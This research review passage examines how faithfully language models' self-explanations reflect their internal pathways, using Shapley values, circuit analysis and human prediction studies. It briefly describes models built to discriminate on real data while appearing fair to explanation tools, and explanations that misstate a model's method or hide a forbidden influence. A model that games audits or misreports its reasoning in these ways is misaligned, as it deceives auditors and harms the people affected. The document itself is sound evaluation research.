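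| Model | Full group changed the answer | Separate subsets each changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 questions | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 questions | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 questions | 7 of 8 |

These results show that different sets of neurons can often produce the same change of answer. They are weaker evidence that the original answer had redundant pathways, because being enough to change an answer is different from being enough to produce it. If overwriting either of two separate subsets makes the model lose "Scar", the model needed both subsets undisturbed, much as it needs both pathways for 36 + 59.

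The effects also accumulated gradually instead of appearing all at once. A scaled-down sum of the neurons' individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. When effects add up this well, the order in which components are turned on hardly matters, and one-at-a-time ablation gives roughly the same relative credits as Shapley values. This is encouraging, but the selection method favoured neurons with strong individual effects and could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

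Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This analysis was exploratory, and Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing the results for one model. The study covers only 10 or 11 two-fact questions per model, and none of the models has more than 1.7 billion parameters.

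### Several accounts of one mechanism

Even complete measurements may fit more than one account of how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and learned to output 1 if exactly one input was 1. They found 85 circuits that each still gave the right output every time with the rest of the network deleted.

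They then interpreted each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that fit the neurons' activity. Several can fit because different combinations of gates can produce the same output. For example, "A or B, but not both" gives the same output as "A without B, or B without A", but through different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues counted every circuit that worked, including any that only added unnecessary connections to a smaller one, so the 85 circuits aren't 85 separate pathways. Counting only minimal circuits would shorten the list, but they report that simplicity alone could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

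As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

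They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If several accounts each let people predict and control a network, a pragmatist might accept any of them, which is close to the behavioural standard. Explanations in words are also less affected by non-uniqueness, because they are less specific than circuit diagrams. For example, "The model worked out the state first" could be true of many different circuits.

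### Different analysts, different circuits

Two competent analysts may explain the same model differently. This matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether analysts who used the same circuit-finding software with different settings would submit the same account.

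The model was again GPT-2 small and the task was again choosing the right name. Mahale varied seven choices: the search method, the ablation method, the source of replacement activity, the measure of success, the cutoff for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers the circuit mainly used and how many components it involved.

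The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common (28%) was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. The choice of success measure had the most influence, and the random seed had almost none. When the success measure was fixed, the statements still differed in 59% of pairs.

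Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Two circuits of such different sizes will usually lead to different statements and can hardly overlap, which helps explain why the median pair shared only 4% of their connections. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits compared in the same way disagreed 38% of the time, so the software did better than chance, but not reliably enough for two analysts to expect the same answer.

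The early-layer and late-layer statements may be compatible, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described has early heads that detect the repeated name and late heads that copy the other one, so each statement could emphasise a different part. But the circuits weren't interchangeable, because knowing which sentences one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right, even among circuits of the same size.

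The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit. It also evaluates explanations by where a computation happens, whereas an explanation in words usually describes what the computation does. Mahale's proposed remedy would work for either kind. An analyst would list the defensible choices in advance and report the share that lead to the same statement. A regulator would accept the statement only if that share was high enough, perhaps 80%. Under the dominant-pathway standard, a report that recall was the strongest pathway would have to include the share of reasonable analyses in which recall came first.

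### Choices hidden in a Shapley value

Shapley values introduce further choices, some of which are hard to see in the final numbers. Kumar and colleagues found that some tools don't estimate the quantity in their own definition. KernelSHAP, a popular way of estimating how much each input contributed, is supposed to replace missing inputs with values that fit the remaining inputs. In practice it draws the replacements without regard to those inputs, so someone who read only the definition would misunderstand the scores.

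This kind of replacement creates combinations that never occurred in training. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. Changing only the third produces impossible data, so the credits depend partly on how the model responds to such data. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic data but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations that KernelSHAP generates, so that the resulting explanations made the models look fair.

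Kumar and colleagues studied inputs, but switching off pathways causes a similar problem. Of the eight combinations in the worked example, only the one with all three pathways running occurs when the model is working normally. The other seven margins come from a model with at least one pathway switched off, a condition it was not trained for. These unusual states strongly affect the Shapley value, because every comparison it averages includes at least one of them.

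Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity condition, which helps make the Shapley formula unique. They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient", and argue that the formula is much less informative when effects don't add up. If an output is the product of several independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets the same credit, even if one is far larger than the rest. The equal credits for 36 + 59 likewise don't show how active either pathway was.

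### The cost of exact values and what sampling achieves

An exact calculation for $n$ pathways needs $2^n$ runs for each prompt, which quickly becomes too many. Twenty pathways need about a million runs, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small would need about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

Sampling makes larger calculations possible by averaging over $m$ random orders instead of all of them. Switching on $n$ pathways in one order takes about $n$ runs and gives one gain for every pathway. The typical error in pathway $i$'s credit is

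$$\text{error}_i \approx \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that pathway's gains across orders. In the worked example, recall's gains over the six orders are 6, 6, 3, 0, 6 and 0, so $\sigma$ is about 2.7. A hundred random orders would give recall's credit of 3.5 with a typical error of 0.27. Reducing the error to 0.027 would take 10,000 orders.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of pathways, so a hundred orders of GPT-2 small's heads would take only about 14,400 runs. But with more pathways, the average share is smaller, so the same error matters more. Sampling is therefore better at finding a few large contributors than at deciding whether a small one exceeds a threshold. For example, Ghorbani and Zou's sampled scores were accurate enough to pick out 20 important filters from more than 17,000.

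In the earlier example, each of the twelve equal pathways has 8.3% of the credit. An analyst would need about 1,100 random orderings of the pathways to reduce the typical error to half the distance between 8.3% and a 10% threshold. That takes roughly 13,000 runs, unless the analyst stores and reuses results for repeated combinations. An exact calculation needs only 4,096 runs.

For explanations in words, deciding which components belong to each pathway may be a bigger obstacle than the number of runs. Such explanations usually distinguish only a few pathways, and three pathways need just eight runs. Some searches that help identify the components take little compute. Gong and colleagues' method needs about two runs per candidate head on each prompt, and scored every head on 48 prompts in six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B. Extra runs reduce sampling error, but they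 don't correct wrongly grouped components or an unsuitable ablation method.

### Models with planted facts

Researchers could settle some of these disputes if they had models whose pathways they already knew. Without such models, they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because these tests make different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies an influential word in the input and constructs an explanation that names it, which serves as a reference in place of known pathways. This reference assumes something like the dominant-pathway standard, because naming one influential word is enough for an explanation to count as faithful.

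Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, came closer to having explanations whose faithfulness is known by editing facts in models. They edited one copy of a model to include the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another to include the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "She is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second, so a good test of faithfulness should give it a higher score for the first copy.

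They tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with several tests. The table shows how often three of the tests scored the faithful explanation higher. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 50%. CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to check whether the same parts of the input contribute to the answer and to the explanation. The filler test replaces the reasoning with dots. The figures for these two tests are for explanations written before the answer.

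| Test | Facts (Qwen, Gemma) | Counting (Qwen, Gemma) | Several steps (Qwen, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler test | 83%, 89% | 63%, 84% | 68%, 59% |
| CC-SHAP | 56%, 60% | 54%, 51% | 44%, 49% |
| Simulatability | 50%, 51% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 51% |

The filler test did best overall. Simulatability did no better than guessing, but the version tested was crude and recorded only whether a small language model guessed the answer correctly. Zaman and Srivastava found that continuous scores usually worked better than pass-or-fail ones for the tests that corrupt the written reasoning. CC-SHAP did poorly, but it scores words in the input and then adds a comparison of its own, so its results don't show that Shapley values are unsuitable for pathways.

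One task comes close to testing redundant pathways. The model must complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to", and it can reach "France" through the fact that Paris is the capital or the fact that Paris is a French city. In one copy of the model, the researchers planted the false fact that Lyon is the capital, so that only the second route should work.

This was the task on which the editing failed. The edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the pairs, and Zaman and Srivastava call the results for this task unreliable. In their main experiments, an edit was a statement added to the prompt. This left the original fact in the model's weights, so a model told that Lyon is the capital of France may still use what it learned about Paris in training.

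Gong and colleagues had more control because they planted backups in a simulation instead of a language model. The simulation contained 100 components that became active only after the primary ones were removed, and 100 that never did anything useful. Ablation scores from the intact system achieved 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, while conditional co-ablation achieved 0.90. When the measurements were much noisier, conditional co-ablation fell to 0.63.

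These testbeds can show whether a method detects a false reason or finds a hidden backup, but not whether it is right to give one pathway 58% of the credit and another 33%. Testing that would require a model with two routes that researchers can remove independently. The analogy task is unsuitable even if the editing works. A capital is also a city, so no consistent edit could remove the city route and keep the capital route. Two unrelated facts, each enough for the answer, would avoid this problem. Researchers could train four versions of a model (with both facts, only the first, only the second, and neither) and compare their margins with those they get by ablating the supposed pathways in the version with both facts.

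## What each standard lets an explanation leave out, and what that costs

Even if researchers could measure every pathway's contribution exactly, they could still disagree about whether omitting a working pathway misleads the reader. Someone who accepts any sufficient pathway considers the omission harmless, but someone who wants every large contributor named does not.

### Five explanations of one answer

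In the worked example, recall contributed 58% of the margin, derivation 33% and the cue 8%. The table applies the four standards to five explanations of "Austin", with the threshold at 10%. The last explanation describes a sensible method that the model never used. For the behavioural standard, a reader takes each explanation at face value and predicts whether "Austin" appears in each of the eight combinations of pathways. The table gives the number of correct predictions.

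| Explanation | Dominant pathway | Threshold | Any sufficient pathway | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I recalled it" | Pass | Fail | Pass | 6 of 8 |
| "I derived it" | Fail | Fail | Pass | 6 of 8 |
| "I did both" | Pass only if it presents recall as the main route | Pass | Pass | 8 or 4, depending on the reader |
| "I followed the cue" | Fail | Fail | Fail | 4 of 8 |
| "I ruled out the other Texan cities" | Fail | Fail | Fail | 6 of 8 |

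The cue did contribute, but "I followed the cue" fails the three pathway standards, just as the invented method does. These verdicts don't distinguish leaving something out from making something up. Barez and colleagues do distinguish the two, and reserve the label "actively misleading" for rationalisations that conceal a bias.

The behavioural scores depend on what the reader has to predict. The invented method gives no information about the pathways, so its reader can only guess "Austin" every time, which is right for six combinations. "I recalled it" does no better. If the questions were about other cities, "I derived it" would probably help more than "I recalled it", and a reader might predict the answers well even from the invented method.

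### What a reader would predict

Blocking recall would leave the margin at 6, because derivation and the cue reach that level without it. A reader told only "I recalled it" would instead expect "Austin" to disappear. A defender of the any-sufficient-pathway standard could correctly reply that the explanation never ruled out other pathways. But someone who asks why the model gave an answer often wants to know what the answer depended on, and this explanation gives only one candidate.

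"I did both" prevents that mistake but doesn't reveal whether the model needed both pathways. A reader who assumes either pathway was enough gets all eight predictions right, but one who assumes the model needed both gets only four right, fewer than a reader who was told "I recalled it".

Adding a true statement about a second pathway can make a reader's predictions worse if the reader misjudges how the pathways combine. To answer 36 + 59, for example, the model needs both a size estimate and the last digit. Each can be present or absent, which gives four cases. A reader who knows only about the size estimate correctly predicts whether the model answers 95 in three of the four cases. A reader who knows about both pathways but thinks either is enough is right in only two.

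### What people infer from partial explanations

When an explanation names one of several causes, people use that choice to infer how the causes combine. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, showed participants two balls rolling towards a third. Each ball first had to pass a blocker. One blocker let balls through 80% of the time, and the other 20%. In one arrangement, both balls had to hit the third to push it through a gate, while in the other, one hit was enough.

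The participants then saw a scene in which both balls got through, but the arrangement was hidden. They read that another person had explained the outcome by naming one of the balls, and judged which arrangement that person had seen on a scale from 0 (certainly one was enough) to 100 (certainly both were needed). The average was 74 when the explanation named the unlikely event and 27 when it named the likely one. These averages come from 143 people and include responses to a similar story about two employees who set off a motion detector.

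The participants' own explanations followed the same pattern. They named the unlikely event 87% of the time when both were needed, but 33% of the time when either was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that both were needed, given that someone named the unlikely event:

$$\frac{0.87}{0.87 + 0.33} = 0.725$$

This is close to the average rating of 74.

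A model could mislead readers with a true statement if it chooses what to mention by a different rule than they expect. Suppose recall rarely runs in this model and derivation almost always does. If the model mentions recall because it contributed most, a reader who knows how often each runs may conclude that the model needed both to produce the answer.

Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, tested partial explanations with a rule much like the one in the worked example. Their 298 participants drew balls from four urns, A to D, and won if they got a coloured ball from C, or from both A and D. The model's answer has the same structure when the cutoff is 4, because "Austin" then requires either recall, or both derivation and the cue.

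All participants saw the results of the same ten draws and then predicted the outcome of all 16 possible draws. One group saw only the results. Another also saw an explanation of each result that named its main cause, according to two psychological theories of how people choose causes. A third group saw explanations naming other causes that had also contributed.

| Explanation | Average correct out of 16 |
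|---|---|
| Main cause | 12.76 |
| None | 11.93 |
| Other true causes | 11.01 |

Naming the main cause helped, which supports the dominant-pathway standard, while naming other true causes was worse than giving no explanation. But no group learned the full rule, and one of the most popular conclusions among people who heard the main cause was that only urn C mattered. Looking only at urn C gives the right answer for 14 of the 16 draws but misses the second way to win. The poor result from naming other true causes doesn't clearly count against the any-sufficient-pathway standard, because the third group's explanations mixed sufficient sets with causes that were not enough alone.

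Readers may not correct a partial explanation even when they can watch the system. Nam, Hughes and colleagues, in *Show and tell*, asked 156 people to work out which parts of a three-part device activated which others. The explanations were always true but not always the most informative ones available. After ten rounds, estimated accuracy was 44% for people who only watched the device, 71% for those who only read explanations, and 67% for those who did both. For 48 of the 53 people who did both, a statistical model that used only the explanations fit their answers better than one that also used what they had watched.

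*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes similar problems with language models. People predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up. They helped less when they didn't address the condition that had changed. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that didn't determine the answer.

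*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they covered). People who received the most sound and complete explanations had three of the four highest scores for understanding the system, while those who received sound but incomplete explanations had some of the lowest. Each version had only four or five participants, and the fuller explanations covered more of a single process, not alternative routes to the same song.

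One sheet in that study showed how the parts of the system worked together. People seldom consulted it, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) investigates whether people notice that an explanation lacks what they want to know or fill the gap with assumptions.

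None of these experiments tests whether readers of a model's explanation can tell redundant pathways from jointly necessary ones. A direct test would use two models with the same two pathways, where one model needs both and the other needs only one. Human readers and language models would receive one of five texts:

- no explanation;
- a description of one pathway;
- a description of both;
- a description of both, with a statement of how they combine;
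- a description of both, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

Readers told only "I did both" would predict each model's answer with one or both pathways blocked, or say they couldn't tell. Because that explanation is equally true of the two models, the experiment would show what readers assume from it.

### Stating how pathways combine

A model could supply the missing information by adding a few words to "I did both", such as "either would have been enough" for "Austin" or "I needed both" for 36 + 59.

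An explanation that names only one pathway but says whether the answer depended on it can be more useful than one that lists every pathway without saying how they combine. A reader told "I recalled it, but I would have answered 'Austin' anyway" can correctly predict that blocking recall won't change the answer, while a reader told only "I did both" can't.

This suggests another standard, under which a reader must be able to work out whether the answer would survive the loss of any of the named pathways. Let $N$ be the set of pathways the explanation names, $U$ the set it leaves out, and $t$ the margin needed for the answer. For every subset $S$ of $N$, the explanation should allow the reader to predict correctly whether

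$$v(S \cup U) \geq t$$

The explanation "I recalled it" fails this test if it means that the answer depended on recall. With recall off, $S$ is empty and $U$ contains derivation and the cue, which still produce a margin of 6.

The idea has precedents. Barez and colleagues, for example, require a faithful explanation to describe how the important factors relate. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build on the view that explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They add that whether an explanation is good depends on what the listener already knows and plans to do. If Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, "I was just in Rome" is a good answer unless Bob knows that it rained there all week.

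This standard works well when there are many pathways. If twelve lookups could each have produced the answer, the explanation can be one sentence stating that any of them was enough, even though none would exceed a 10% threshold. Even a complicated arrangement may have a short description. If any five of ten pathways are enough, there are 252 minimal sufficient sets, but "any five of the ten" covers them all.

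The main difficulty is that a model may lack information about how its pathways combine. Both recall and derivation were active when it answered, so that run doesn't show what would have happened without one of them. The model would probably have to learn this from experiments on its own components, like those Pres and colleagues propose for training self-consistency. Checking an explanation that names $k$ pathways takes up to $2^k$ runs, which is only four for two pathways. The result also depends on the ablation method and the cutoff.

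The standard also doesn't specify which pathways to name. It accepts "I recalled it, but I would have answered 'Austin' anyway", which names only recall. The right choice depends on how the reader intends to use the explanation.

### Predicting a changed model

The threshold standard, along with a description of how the pathways combine, works best for a developer who plans to retrain or remove part of a model. A developer who knew only the strongest pathway, or only one sufficient pathway, would overestimate the effect of removing it.

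The threshold may need to be lower than for explaining the original answer. Removing recall changes derivation's Shapley value to 4.5 and the cue's to 1.5, raising the cue's share from 8% to 25%. A 10% threshold applied before the removal therefore leaves out the cue, even though the cue exceeds that threshold afterwards.

The developer also needs to know which dormant backups would take over. An explanation could get credit for that information under the behavioural standard, but only if the tests include changes to the model itself.

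### Finding a forbidden influence

Suppose the cue is a leaked answer key instead of an earlier mention of Texas. The key gets 8% of the credit, so a standard with a 10% threshold would leave it out, and a hint test would miss it too. An auditor would see the key's influence only after blocking recall, when removing the key lowers the margin from 6 to 3.

The auditor needs to know about the leaked answer key even if it contributed little, because a rule against using leaked answers normally prohibits any use, not just use that accounts for more than 10% of the margin. A small average share can also hide serious effects on particular people. If a gender pathway has no effect on 980 job applications but fully determines the outcome of another 20, its average share is only 2%.

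In *How do I fool you?* (2019), researchers asked 41 domain experts whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. The experts saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it. Their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in what they saw. Explanations that left these out led experts to trust a model that others distrusted after seeing how it worked.

A threshold standard is most useful to an auditor if the threshold is close to zero for prohibited influences. It should still exceed the measurement error, or every explanation might have to mention race and gender because of noise. Behavioural monitoring is a useful second check because it can detect influences that researchers haven't traced to a pathway, but it can miss influences that redundancy hides.

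### Locating a fault

If Texas moved its capital to Waco, "Austin" would become the wrong answer. A developer who heard "I recalled it" would correct the recall pathway, but the model would still answer "Austin" with a margin of 6. Correcting only the derivation pathway would fail in the same way. To remove the mistake, the developer would have to find every pathway that can produce it on its own.

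The dominant-pathway standard gives a reasonable place to start repairs, but doesn't show when to stop. A threshold standard is better because the explanation must include both pathways, although it could miss faults spread over many small ones. The any-sufficient-pathway standard is the least helpful, since the explanation could include a different pathway after each repair.

When a model needs several pathways to produce an answer, knowing what each contributes can narrow the search for the cause of an error. If Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 94 to 36 + 59, the last digit would be wrong, and the lookup would be the likely source. If it answered 105, the size estimate would be the likelier source. The model's claim that it carried the one would send a developer looking for a step that doesn't exist. Barez and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a self-driving car's vision system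 detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the car's explanation reports no obstacles ahead, engineers may investigate the wrong failure.

### Helping a user check an answer

For a user who only wants to know whether "Austin" is correct, "I derived it" is more useful than "I recalled it" because it gives the user two facts to look up, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, rather than only the answer itself. Under the dominant-pathway standard, however, only "I recalled it" is acceptable.

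The behavioural standard suits this use best if testers measure whether users accept correct answers and catch wrong ones. An explanation can help even if it describes a method the model never used. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases but justifies it with textbook medical knowledge, which a doctor can verify. They warn that such explanations may encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors that would be visible in the actual computation.

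The benefit also depends on who checks the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical language may convince a layperson even when a doctor would recognise that the reasoning is flawed. Tests with experts therefore don't establish that an explanation will help patients.

A more complete explanation can also mislead, because "I did both" may sound like confirmation from two sources. Sengupta and colleagues' worry about false agreement applies if the model learned both pathways from the same texts. An error in those texts could affect both pathways, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.
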